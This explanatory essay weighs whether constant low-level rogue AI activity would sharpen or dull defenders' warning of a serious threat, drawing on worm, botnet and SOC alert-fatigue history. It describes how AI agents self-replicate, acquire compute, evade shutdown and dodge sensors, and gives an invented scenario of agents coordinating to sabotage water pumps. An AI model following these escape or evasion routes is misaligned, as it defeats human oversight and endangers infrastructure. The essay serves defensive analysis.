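# Would constant low-level rogue AI activity sharpen or dull defenders' ability to warn of a serious AI threat?

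## Rogue AI as a constant background, and what warning requires

A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control of any person or organisation entitled to direct it. Rogue AI was hypothetical for years, but it reached the news in 2026 after AI agents (models that plan, act through software tools, observe the result and repeat) got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. Such incidents may stay rare, or they may become a permanent nuisance, as computer viruses and phishing did. If they do become permanent, network defenders would face constant, mostly minor rogue activity. It is an open question whether this would make them better or worse at noticing a rare and serious threat.

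The definition depends on control, not motive. A cyber security expert quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* objected to the word "rogue" in July 2026. The expert argued that the testers had relaxed security controls and measured success by whether the models reached an objective, and that capability is not intent. This is fair criticism of stories about machines longing for freedom, but it changes little for a defender, who has to find and remove an intruding agent whatever caused its behaviour. Some cases are borderline. A criminal who uses a lawfully downloaded model to steal passwords is misusing AI, but the model is rogue only if the criminal loses control of it, for example by releasing it as a self-copying agent that cannot be called back.

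### How a rogue population could sustain itself

The best-known account of how rogue AI could become permanent comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) recounts that METR proposed in July 2023 to study whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. METR published "The Rogue Replication Threat Model" in 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits that work with identifying agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct threat.

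The sequence begins when a model leaves its developer's control. It might copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server, a thief might steal them, or the model might be open-weight, meaning anyone can download it. The agent then needs computing power, which it could rent with earned or stolen money or seize by breaking into other people's machines. On each new machine, it installs the weights and the software that lets the model act, then starts a copy that repeats the process. The copies also have to survive attempts to remove them by hiding, moving or running in too many places at once. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a self-sustaining population that outlives its original task and runs without anyone's authorisation.

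Whether a population sustains itself comes down to additions and losses. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, write the change in the number of active agents, N, over one interval as

N(κq − μ)

where q is the chance that an agent's attempt to add copies succeeds, κ is the average number of copies a success adds, and μ is the share of existing agents lost in the same interval through detection, expired credentials or exhausted budgets. Suppose one attempt in ten succeeds and each success adds two copies. The population then gains 20% per interval, and it grows if defenders and accidents remove less than that and shrinks if they remove more.

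Endemic activity means incidents that continue at a steady or slowly changing level and never die out, as with an established disease. The equation as it stands produces this only if gains and losses match exactly, which is unlikely. The level could also hold steady if losses rose as the population grew, because more agents attract more detection, or if vulnerable machines ran short. Crawley and Tanaka mention both as extensions of their model. A steady supply of new escapes would have the same effect. If defenders remove 30% of agents per interval against gains of 20%, the population shrinks by a tenth each time, but 50 new arrivals per interval would keep it at 500. So rogue AI could become endemic even if no population of agents sustained itself unaided, as long as laboratories, companies and careless users kept losing control of new ones.

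When agents collaborate, their chance of success rises with the size of the group. Crawley and Tanaka derive a critical population size, below which a group shrinks and above which it grows rapidly, even if no single agent becomes more capable. They call their model a toy and do not offer it as a forecast. Still, it implies a problem for anyone trying to give warning, because a population could go from tolerable to dangerous while every agent that defenders captured looked the same as before.

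### How close this is in late 2026

Rogue agents now cause occasional incidents, but nobody has documented a population of them sustaining itself outside a laboratory. Tests suggest that such a population may be months away on cheap, poorly protected devices, but nobody knows how far off one is on well-defended networks.

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, similarly counts break-ins and break-outs as having happened and full escape as still hypothetical. But laboratory results have moved quickly. In 2025, *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues) tested five leading models and found no credible threat of self-replication. The models could rent cloud servers and write self-spreading programs, but they struggled with customer identity checks and with setting up copies that lasted. About a year later, Air and colleagues ran the whole sequence from break-in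 to working copy. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, installed a working copy of an open-weight model on the target in 81% of the runs it did not refuse; Claude Opus 4, nine months older, did so in 6%. A smaller open-weight model copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), a worm driven by a model that fits on a single graphics processor spread through an isolated test network. Its individual attacks were fragile, but the surviving copies kept trying until an attack worked.

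The newest evidence concerns household devices. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports tests at the AI company Anthropic in which small models completed many of the separate steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a larger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, reached all eight machines of a simulated network in four of five trials. When earlier copies had left them notes, small models' success at the setup task rose from 45% to as much as 84%. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They expected any resulting replicator to spread slowly, doubling over days, but to be hard to eliminate because it would have no central point to shut off.

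These results came from tests on weakly defended machines. Air and colleagues gave each target machine one easy flaw and no further defences. Gregory Kurtzer, a software executive quoted by Nolan, pointed out that Anthropic's researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without passwords. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two studies from 2025, including RepliBench, and concluded that neither showed an agent sustaining itself through a realistic chain of obstacles. The 2026 experiments come closer to showing this, but still do not. Anthropic advised hardening systems but also said to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

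A permanent rogue AI presence would not by itself mean disaster. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says the harm from a replicating agent could range from the annoyance of a nasty spam bot to costly cyberattacks. Defenders most need to catch coordinated threats, in which many AI systems, or many copies of one, work toward the same harmful goal.

### Two kinds of warning, and five steps

Strategic warning is notice that a large threat is forming, early enough to prepare for it or prevent it. Tactical warning is notice that a particular attack is imminent or under way. Everyday incidents give defenders practice at tactical warning, since each is a small attack that somebody has to spot. Strategic warning depends on seeing a pattern across many incidents, which may not be visible in any single one.

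An invented case shows the difference between tactical and strategic warning. A technician at a water utility finds a small AI model running on two television boxes in the meeting rooms. It has done nothing except use some bandwidth and copy itself, and offices around the country report the same thing every week. But on one box, the model has left notes for later copies that contain the maintenance schedules of eleven other water utilities. Copies at those utilities hold similar lists, because together they are preparing to stop the pumps. Tactical warning would be an alarm when the first pump receives a false command, while strategic warning would mean somebody working out what the lists were for weeks earlier.

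For that to happen, a warning system has to get through five steps.

Warning requires collecting reports. If rogue agents have been turning up for years, the utility probably has a scanner that looks for them, a form to fill in and perhaps a legal duty to file it. But a technician who has cleaned forty of these machines since spring might instead wipe the two new ones and tell nobody, and the notes would be lost. Reid and colleagues also see a structural problem. No platform sits between agents on the open internet, so by default nobody can watch the whole population, and organisations tend to keep what they learn from incidents to themselves.

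Defenders also need a baseline, a measure of the normal level and pattern of activity. Without endemic activity, investigators who found an AI model running in a television box would be startled and would take the device apart. If such cases were common, the discovery alone would not be a warning sign, but a national centre with thousands of past cases could know that ordinary replicators take computing time and never collect maintenance schedules, and so notice one that did. That knowledge helps only if the baseline excludes the activity defenders are trying to detect. If the coordinated group had been growing slowly for two years, the centre would regard its lists as normal. The baseline would also shift as the population of agents changed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies better at evading detection would displace the others, which would leave defenders measuring the agents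 that hide badly.

The volume of incidents most directly affects triage, which is deciding which reports to investigate when there are too many to investigate them all. Software trained on past incidents might close the routine reports in seconds and move the one with the strange file to the top. A cruder rule, written to keep the queue short, would mark any infection of a meeting-room device as low priority, and no human would open the file.

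If an analyst does open the report, a library of earlier agents makes the pattern easier to interpret, since the analyst can see that the notes share a format with notes from another utility and match no known family. But the analyst may also settle for a familiar explanation, "another television-box replicator," because it accounts for nearly everything in the report. Among thousands of incidents, some will also seem connected when they are not, and an analyst who has investigated several of these false connections will be slower to believe that this one is real.

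The last step is getting someone to act, which here means persuading twelve utilities to disconnect their control systems and run the pumps by hand, at real expense, on the evidence of some text files. Years of small incidents may have given defenders a list of telephone numbers, a rehearsed procedure and officials who know what a replicator is. But those officials may also have sat through monthly briefings about rogue AI in the water sector after which nothing happened. Authority is another difficulty. Reid and colleagues note that stopping a failure that spreads across shared infrastructure takes several operators at once, and that it is unclear what legal cover an operator would have for ordering such a halt.

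The steps form a chain, so the warning fails if any step fails. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chain would work about 59% of the time. If long practice raised the baseline step to 99% but the load lowered triage to 60%, the chain would work only about 43% of the time. Constant activity could therefore improve most of what defenders do and still make their warnings less reliable.

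### False alarms and real but minor incidents

In the study of detection, the signal is the evidence left by what defenders are looking for, here a coordinated threat. Noise is everything else they receive that could be mistaken for the signal or hide it. A hit is an alarm raised when the threat is present, and a miss is a failure to raise one when it is present. A false alarm is an alert or warning with no real threat behind it. The base rate is the share of all incidents that belong to the threat. When it is very low, most alarms will be false even if analysts are careful. For example, if one incident in 10,000 belongs to a coordinated attack, and analysts mistakenly escalate one in every hundred of the rest, they will raise about a hundred false alarms for each correct one.

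Most endemic incidents would not be false alarms in this sense. A scanner that finds an unauthorised agent in an ordinary television box has correctly detected a rogue AI. The report is noise to anyone trying to tell whether a coordinated threat is forming, but it leads to a false alarm about such a threat only if somebody mistakes the box for part of a larger attack and issues a warning.

The distinction between false alarms and real but minor incidents affects nearly every comparison between rogue AI and other fields. A more accurate detector gives fewer false alarms without missing more threats, while making the same detector less sensitive reduces false alarms but misses more threats. A detector that reports real but minor agents is already working properly, so greater accuracy would not reduce its reports, and making it less sensitive would leave some of those agents running. Real incidents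 take more work to deal with, because somebody has to clean the machine, but defenders learn more from them. Each yields a specimen, a method of entry and perhaps a set of notes, whereas a false alarm mostly yields information about the detector. People may also react differently, since many false warnings teach them to doubt the source, while many true but harmless incidents may lead them to trust the source completely and conclude that rogue AI is harmless. Evidence about one reaction therefore may not apply to the other.

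On one view, constant rogue activity would strengthen AI defense as endemic cybercrime strengthened computer security. Defenders would acquire sensors, baselines, trained analysts and the habit of sharing incidents. They would already know what ordinary rogue agents looked like, and a coordinated threat would have to form while they were watching.

The opposing view is that constant rogue activity would overload triage and cause habituation, a weaker response to a signal after repeated exposure to it without serious consequences. Defenders would get used to rogue agents and have too little time to examine them closely, so they would mistake the early signs of a coordinated threat for routine activity.

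## The case that constant incidents build defences: the record of cybercrime

Cybercrime is the nearest precedent for endemic rogue AI. Self-copying programs have troubled the internet since 1988. Most have done limited harm, and a whole profession now works to stop them. Optimists expect rogue agents to have the same effect. They argue that frequent incidents persuade organisations to pay for sensors, which over the years establish a baseline of normal activity. Analysts train on daily cases instead of relying on exercises and old reports, and organisations that keep suffering the same attacks begin to warn one another. Because the losses never stop, funding also continues between crises, when a defence built for one rare disaster would start to look wasteful.

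The argument is appealing largely because, if rogue AI stayed rare, the people facing the first serious case would never have handled one and would not know whom to call. Something similar happened in computer security in 1988.

### The Morris worm and the first response team

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, began spreading across the internet, which then mostly connected researchers. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone having to open or run it. It deleted nothing, but it copied itself so often that it overloaded the computers it entered.

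The usual figure in histories is that the worm infected about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then online. GAO (1989), the audit office of the US Congress, traced this figure to an estimate that 10% of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were infected. Somebody had then applied that rate to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users estimated 1,000 to 3,000 infected machines. No organisation was responsible for counting infections, so defenders did not know how large the attack was even after they had stopped it.

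They also had to improvise the response. GAO found that people who spotted the worm did not know where to report it, and that many of the part-time staff who ran the machines lacked the expertise to recognise an attack. Some sites disconnected from the network, which kept the worm out but also cut them off from the repairs that programmers at Berkeley were posting there. According to a chronology in the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988), a warning sent from Harvard early on 3 November took 26 hours to reach MIT. Most sites were clean within about two days. The department's papers credit an "old boy network" of computer scientists and say that government staff did not do the work.

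Two officials at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, had spent 72 hours answering queries and coordinating the universities. According to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), they never wanted to do it again but realised that similar attacks would probably keep coming, and Scherlis wrote a memo proposing a permanent team. On 14 November, twelve days after the worm appeared, a DARPA official and the head of a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University agreed to create one, which became the CERT Coordination Center, the first computer emergency response team. It began with five people and a list of more than 100 specialists who would help with problems in their fields. It could recommend action but had no power to order it.

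This story supports the optimists less than it first seems to. A single shock led to the creation of CERT, and steady low-level incidents had little to do with it, since the CERT Coordination Center counted just six incidents in 1988. Other teams soon followed, including one at the Department of Energy. According to the official history of FIRST, an international forum of such teams, they had trouble working together, and another major incident struck in October 1989. FIRST was founded the next year. If scares build institutions, defenders might do better with a serious scare every few years and quiet in between than with constant minor incidents.

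The timing supports this objection for the founding of the institutions, but it explains less well why they lasted. DARPA expected to fund CERT for perhaps three to five years, until internet users saw its value and other funding became available. CERT's caseload rose from 132 incidents in 1989 to 1,334 in 1993, and a team with six cases a year would have found it harder to justify its funding. *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023), from CERIAS, Purdue University's security research centre, also casts doubt on whether the shock was enough by itself. Researchers in 1988 mostly studied cryptography and proofs that programs were correct. The worm showed that security was a wider subject, but it took years of further worms and other malware to persuade people, and until the late 1990s many academics still thought of security as careful housekeeping.

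This history suggests that people found defensive institutions after a shock, and that a steady caseload then keeps those institutions open. It is only one history, and we have no comparison case in which the Morris worm struck and no further incidents followed. But if this reading is right, rogue AI could be endemic for years without leading anyone to create a CERT for it, provided that the incidents stayed mild enough. An agent wasting some electricity on a television box would not prompt anyone to call for a new institution.

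### What the sensors caught

Defenders built network telescopes and honeypots, which are useful only because malicious traffic is constant. A network telescope is a block of internet addresses that no computer uses. Nobody has a good reason to contact those addresses, so whatever arrives is a scan, an attack or a mistake. A honeypot is a decoy computer that its owner leaves open to attack to collect samples of whatever breaks in. Without malicious traffic, both would sit idle, and their owners would eventually switch them off to save money. Defenders could fairly easily build equivalents for rogue AI agents, such as a decoy server with a graphics processor and a weak password.

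A third instrument pools the records of ordinary firewalls, the filters that block unwanted connections. The SANS Institute, a security training company, does this with volunteers at its Internet Storm Center. The centre's *ISC History and Overview* explains that thousands of sensors send records of blocked traffic to a shared database called DShield, where software and people look for changes. It compares the centre to a weather service, which puts cheap instruments in as many places as possible because no single one can detect a storm.

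Its first success came on 22 March 2001, as *It's been 10 years* (Esler, 2009) recounts. Sensors recorded a rise in probes, first from dozens of machines and then from hundreds, aimed at the part of a server that translates internet names into addresses. Within an hour of the first report, several analysts had agreed that the incident was global and had asked security staff around the world to check their systems. Within three hours, an administrator in the Netherlands found infected machines and sent in a copy of the worm, now known as Li0n. The analysts took it apart and wrote a program to detect it. They sent a warning and the program to 200,000 people fourteen hours after the rise began, little more than half the time a single message had taken to get from Harvard to MIT in 1988.

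Li0n supports several links of the chain. The analysts had sensors and a baseline, and the pooled logs showed what no single organisation's logs would have. The analysts also had recent experience. *Worm Targeting Linux Could Cause Serious Damage* (Olavsrud, 2001) reported the next day that the worm resembled Ramen, which had attacked similar machines in January. The case also bears on the objection about shocks. The sensor network started in 1999 as part of preparations for the year 2000, when people feared that old software would fail on 1 January. The date passed without much trouble, and a monitoring project built for one day would normally have ended there. But there were still daily attacks to monitor, and the network was still running fourteen months later.

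The best measurement of a new attack rising above the usual background comes from Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers from November 2008. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, cites figures from a network telescope at SRI International, a research institute. For most of 20 November, about 3,000 infected computers an hour tried to get in, only slightly more than the older worms still in circulation produced. The number began to climb at six in the evening and was 115,000 an hour by nine the next morning.

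A jump of nearly forty times is impossible to miss, and traffic from the leftover worms did not obscure it. But a program that sent only a hundred probes an hour to the same telescope would have raised the total by about 3%, which an analyst might easily have taken for ordinary variation. The telescope therefore gave good warning of threats that produced a lot of traffic compared with the background. The warning also came late. Conficker was already spreading out of control by the morning the curve became unmistakable, so this was tactical warning at best.

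Over time, the simplest baseline, the number of incidents, also stopped being useful. CERT's count had reached 2,412 a year by 1995, and it kept rising. In a notice that CDRinfo reproduced, CERT announced that it would stop publishing these totals from 2004, because automated tools had made attacks so common that the number of reports was a poor measure of their scope or effect. It promised to work on better measures. A weekly tally of captured rogue agents would probably stop being useful too, and sooner, since agents can copy themselves faster than criminals can write new tools. Defenders would then need baselines of behaviour, such as what agents collect and whether they leave notes for one another.

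The other problem is that attackers study the sensors. Conficker's second version, released at the end of December 2008, avoided internet addresses linked to researchers and known honeypots. While defenders learn about attackers over years of observation, attackers also learn where the sensors are, so the samples that decoys still catch come increasingly from careless attackers.

### Conficker and the value of having done it before

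The Conficker worm is the best evidence that constant activity trains people. It built a botnet, a network of hijacked computers run by a remote controller. Every day, each infected machine used a formula to generate a new list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. The controller had to register only one of those names to take command. But anyone who worked out the formula could generate the same list in advance and register the names first.

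Defenders already knew this method from a recent failed attempt. In late 2008 the security firm FireEye and several partners registered domain names before the controllers of Srizbi, a botnet that sent a large share of the world's spam, could register them. This kept the criminals out for about two weeks, until FireEye could no longer afford the fees and they regained control of the botnet.

Conficker was already spreading by then, and many of the same people joined the effort against it that winter. One of the fifteen members interviewed by the Rendon Group guessed that 80–90% of the people involved would also appear in other such efforts. They remembered why the campaign against Srizbi had failed, so this time they asked ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, to waive its fees. ICANN had never received such a request for a security problem, and it agreed. The core members met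 at an unrelated conference in Atlanta on 3–4 February 2009. By 12 February, when Microsoft announced the Conficker Working Group, its members had registered every domain name that the worm would use for the next ten days.

The worm's author was watching, and around the end of February researchers identified a new version that would draw on 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April. The names were spread over more than 100 national domains, which separate organisations ran under separate laws. The group had less than three weeks to persuade those organisations to help, and most of them did. In March, human error left a few names unblocked, and nearly a million machines moved to the new version, but by 1 April the group had blocked the whole list. The author never used the botnet for a major attack. In April it briefly delivered spam software and fake antivirus programs, apparently for a criminal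 gang that had rented access.

Most members gave the blocking at least part of the credit for this. That can't be confirmed, because the publicity may have scared the author off, or the author may never have planned anything worse. The group's lessons were of more lasting use. Microsoft later called the outcome "a partial win for the bad guys", because the infected machines remained a danger, but it said the group's thinking was the foundation for Microsoft's later operations against the Waledac, Rustock and Kelihos botnets. ICANN (2010) also reviewed nearly a year of containment work to find lessons for defending against future attacks on the naming system.

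The same episode shows that practice helped defenders with the early steps of warning. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw on 23 October 2008, while botnet specialists were meeting near Washington, and they agreed to watch for a worm that exploited it. The worm appeared four weeks later. The specialists' agreement was close to strategic warning, and it came from a community that existed because botnets were an everyday problem. But too few people acted on the warning. One security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009, and a year after the worm's release it still infected between five and thirteen million machines.

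Interpretation was the weakest step. Researchers understood how Conficker worked within weeks, but they never found out what it was for. Their theories included a platform for fraud, a state's weapon, a test of the defenders and a decoy to draw attention from other botnets that were stealing money. Experience had taught them to analyse malicious code but not to infer its author's plans, which strategic warning of a coordinated threat would require. Rogue agents' plans might be easier to discover, because the agents often write them down in ordinary language, though an agent that expected capture could stop doing so.

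### Sharing, and the law and money behind it

The Conficker group worked because rival companies told each other what they knew. Governments had been promoting this kind of sharing since May 1998, when a directive from President Clinton encouraged critical infrastructure industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres. Companies in the same sector use these centres to pool reports of attacks, usually without naming the victim. The financial industry opened the first centre in 1999.

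An early test showed that such a centre could warn its members without helping anyone else. In February 2000, floods of junk traffic knocked Yahoo, eBay and other large websites offline. The Associated Press reported soon afterwards that some banks had received detailed warnings through their new centre at least four days earlier. Banks had agreed to share information because the centre promised to keep its reports confidential, but this secrecy also kept the warnings from the companies that needed them. Nobody passed the warnings to the FBI either.

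The pattern recurred in 2009 with the Conficker group, whose members generally felt that they gave information to the US government and got none back, except through personal friends. One described the government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", although it did fund SRI's analysis of the worm. In 2023, after 35 years of constant attacks, CERIAS still complained that some organisations refuse to disclose break-ins, that agencies classify too much, and that the information that is shared often arrives late or incomplete. Repeated attacks have made sharing common among specialists who trust each other, but have done much less to encourage it between institutions whose lawyers don't trust each other.

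In the United States, the law meant to reassure those lawyers is in doubt. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share technical signs of an attack with federal agencies or one another. Congress passed it after companies had asked for such a legal framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. The Act lapsed on 30 September 2025, during a dispute over the federal budget. When Congress revived it that November, Cybersecurity Dive reported that officials and executives feared the government had been receiving less information about threats in the meantime, though there was no count to confirm this. The revival lasted only until 30 January 2026. President Trump signed another extension on 3 February, which applied retroactively, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015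 Through September*.

As of early December 2026, the act is in force under another temporary extension, which expires on 11 December. Banks, utilities and other industries want it extended to 2035 (DiMolfetta 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). They hope to attach the extension to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The obstacle is that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). The standoff has lasted for more than a year (Starks 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

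*AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that associations of infrastructure operators now cite AI threats as a reason to renew the law quickly. As the optimists expect, steady attacks are creating demand for better defences. So far, that demand has won a series of short extensions. Constant incidents can make a whole industry want to share information without persuading the one senator whose agreement it needs.

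Losses have attracted money more reliably, but mainly for defences that somebody can sell. Endemic malware created a security industry worth many billions of dollars. This market indirectly funds the Storm Center, which the SANS Institute pays for from the tuition fees of people training for security jobs. The institute's degree students also practise on live attacks against honeypots they set up themselves. But few customers pay for monitoring of the whole internet. FireEye lost control of the Srizbi botnet because it could not keep paying domain registration fees. The Conficker group relied on volunteers who worked nights and weekends, and several described exhaustion. One member remarked that companies could earn money by cleaning up infected machines for a particular internet provider's customers, but nobody had found a way to fund the same work for everyone else. The same pattern would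 probably occur with rogue AI. Companies would buy protection for their own machines, but warning of a coordinated threat depends on searching for patterns across all machines, which would need public money or charity.

### SolarWinds: did the apparatus catch a strategic threat?

By 2020 every part of the chain was in place, and a patient adversary tested it. SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps administrators monitor their networks. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, were inside the company's systems by September 2019. In February 2020 they added a backdoor to Orion's code. From late March, SolarWinds unknowingly distributed it in a routine update that carried the company's digital signature, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The intruders exploited only a small share of these customers, including nine federal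 agencies and about 100 companies, according to White House officials.

Honeypots and telescopes had nothing to detect, because the intruders did not scan the internet for victims. Victims let them in by following good security practice and installing an update. The federal government also had EINSTEIN, a sensor system that inspects traffic at the edge of civilian agencies' networks, but it missed the operation for more than eight months after the update went out. EINSTEIN compared traffic with signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks, and nobody had seen this one before. The hidden code stayed inactive for up to two weeks, then disguised its messages as Orion's normal reports.

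GAO had criticised EINSTEIN for this in 2016, because it looked for known attacks and not for departures from a baseline of normal network behaviour. This counts against the view that constant incidents build defences. Thirty years of constant attacks had given the government a huge library of old threats, because each incident adds an entry with little effort. A working baseline is harder to build, and the daily caseload had created less pressure to build one, since most attacks resemble those of the day before. Like the sharing act, the programme that runs EINSTEIN depends on temporary legislation, and the September stopgap extended both (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*).

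FireEye, the firm from the Srizbi campaign, uncovered the operation in late 2020 because it was one of the victims. According to its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, a member of its security staff noticed that an employee had two phones registered for logging in to the company's network, and rang the employee, who said the second phone was not his. Investigators then traced the intrusion back to the server that ran Orion, took the software apart and found the hidden entrance. FireEye disclosed the theft of its own hacking tools on 8 December and the compromise of Orion on 13 December.

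Other people had come close months earlier. Volexity, a smaller security firm, had fought the same intruders at an American think tank three times. In the summer of 2020 it suspected the think tank's Orion server but could not establish how they had got in. *Wired* reported in 2023 that the Justice Department had noticed strange traffic from a trial copy of Orion in late May 2020. The department called in outside investigators and contacted SolarWinds, whose engineers found no flaw in their code, and the inquiry lapsed. At least two competent teams therefore had reason to suspect Orion about half a year before the public did. Analysts had recognised Li0n in 2001 because firewall logs from around the world went into one database, but no database collected the suspicions about Orion, which stayed in confidential investigations for separate clients.

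Trained people, rather than the sensors or the sharing arrangements, gave warning of a strategic threat, though belatedly and with some luck. FireEye could afford to employ them because break-ins are common enough to support a large company that investigates them. They had often seen intruders use stolen passwords and knew that an extra phone might be a sign of this. Once they had published their findings, the other defences worked fast. The government could load the new signatures into EINSTEIN and search its stored records. Within days FireEye, Microsoft and the company that had registered the intruders' main domain name turned that name into a kill switch for the hidden code, much as the Conficker group had used domain names against a botnet eleven years before.

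SolarWinds was espionage by people, and rogue agents might be clumsier or louder. But a group of agents that could choose its methods would have good reason to copy the SolarWinds intruders, moving through trusted software and stolen accounts while honeypots caught cruder agents. The sign that exposed the intruders was also ordinary, since employees often buy new phones. Somebody had to find it odd and have time to call a colleague, and an analyst with several hundred other alerts waiting might not have done so.

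## The case that constant noise wears defenders down: overloaded security teams

Most large organisations watch their networks from a security operations centre (SOC), a team that receives alerts from detection software and decides which to investigate. Pessimists expect constant rogue AI activity to make these teams worse at their job. Software can raise alerts much faster than employers can hire analysts to read them, so analysts have less and less time for each one. Managers want the queue cleared, and analysts learn from experience that almost every alert turns out to be nothing. Pessimists expect that when a coordinated threat sets off its first alerts, an analyst will close them along with the rest. They expect officials and the public to get used to rogue activity too, though more slowly, as each year's level becomes what people expect the next year.

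In this account, even diligent, well-trained analysts can miss a serious threat. Nearly all alerts are harmless, and an analyst who investigated every one properly would leave thousands unread. Giving each alert a quick look is therefore sensible on ordinary days, but it makes the team likely to miss a serious threat whose first signs look ordinary.

### Nine people and 115 million alerts

The fullest measurements of this workload come from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has thousands of servers and more than 17,000 users. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115.6 million alerts from its network monitoring software between April 2018 and July 2022. The nine-person security team faced an average of about 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020, and just under 25,000 from December 2020, with better-tuned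 rules. The number also jumped without warning, for instance in early 2022, when scanning for a newly discovered flaw in the Log4j software was widespread.

For the later period, the researchers worked out what lay behind each of 14.4 million alerts.

| Cause of the alert | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True attack (an intruder got in or did damage) | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attempt at an attack | 3,948,645 | 27% |
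| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

About one alert in 13,000 belonged to a true attack. The largest group was benign triggers, alerts that correctly matched their rule but had a harmless explanation known to the organisation, such as a security test by a hired contractor. Some of these explanations were not well known, however. The most persistent apparent attacker in the records, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up and never documented. Even with two of the centre's own analysts helping to sort the alerts, nearly a quarter had no clear cause, and some of those may have come from unnoticed attacks.

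Constant low-level rogue AI activity would mostly resemble the failed attempts, which were real hostile activity that did no harm. Each attempt was hardly worth an analyst's time, but some came before something worse. In October 2021 an unknown party scanned the centre's machines on five days and set off five alerts, which drew no attention. At 3:42 a.m. on 10 November, the same party found a database account without a password. Within two minutes the intruder had downloaded malicious software to the server, which then began attacking other organisations.

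The break-in itself raised no alert, but the server then set off 1,100 in under four hours, almost 8,000 times the centre's average of 0.14 per machine over the same period. Even so, nearly three and a half hours passed before an analyst noticed, at 7:11, and cut the server off. The delay fits a wider pattern in the centre's records. More attacks began outside working hours than within them, but discoveries were most common on Mondays and between eight and ten in the morning. The centre is staffed around the clock, but with fewer people at night.

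### How triage becomes the closing of tickets

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21, most of them in Britain. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false positives and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. One lead analyst said in an interview, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives", and added that the team had to look at them anyway.

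When the researchers asked analysts what they meant by this, most of the 99% turned out to be benign triggers, which are alarms set off by harmless activity. One centre's customer sold a piece of furniture, apparently a fold-down table, with "drop table" in its name. Those words are also a database command to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The centre could not switch off the rule because a real attacker would use the same words. In another organisation, analysts investigated a surge of strange traffic until they learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them.

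Some centres also judge analysts by how many tickets they close (a ticket is the record opened for each alert or case). Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, interviewed 18 analysts and managers and concluded that counts of incidents and average response times were poor measures of success, because one incident can matter far more than another. Such targets would discourage the work that strategic warning needs. An analyst who spends the afternoon investigating why a television box holds the maintenance schedules of eleven water utilities would close one ticket and score below a colleague who marked forty boxes as routine.

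Pressure can also make analysts report too much. An engineer whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed said that analysts at firms that monitor other companies' networks are often afraid of missing something, so they pass on a great many alarms to be safe. This protects the monitoring firm from blame but leaves the customer to decide which warnings to believe. If national centres for rogue AI behaved the same way, utilities and banks would receive a steady stream of cautious notices and learn to skim them.

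The interviews are good evidence that analysts find the volume tiring and have incentives to work fast, but weaker evidence that they miss more attacks as a result. Alahmadi and colleagues warn that tedious checking can burn people out and eventually desensitise them, but they base this on earlier research and did not measure how many real attacks their interviewees missed. Habituation experiments are better suited to that question because researchers can plant a known threat and count how often people miss it.

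### The alarms at Target

In the best-known case of an ignored alarm, thieves stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target in late 2013. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the theft from press reports and outside analyses. The thieves stole a refrigeration contractor's login and were inside Target's network by 12 November. Around 28 November, antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on one of Target's servers. On 30 November the thieves installed a program there to send out the stolen data, and they updated it twice in the next few days. The installation and both updates set off urgent alerts from Target's malware detector. The thieves began moving the data out on 2 December and continued for about two weeks. Target's executives testified that they learned of the breach from the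 Department of Justice on 12 December.

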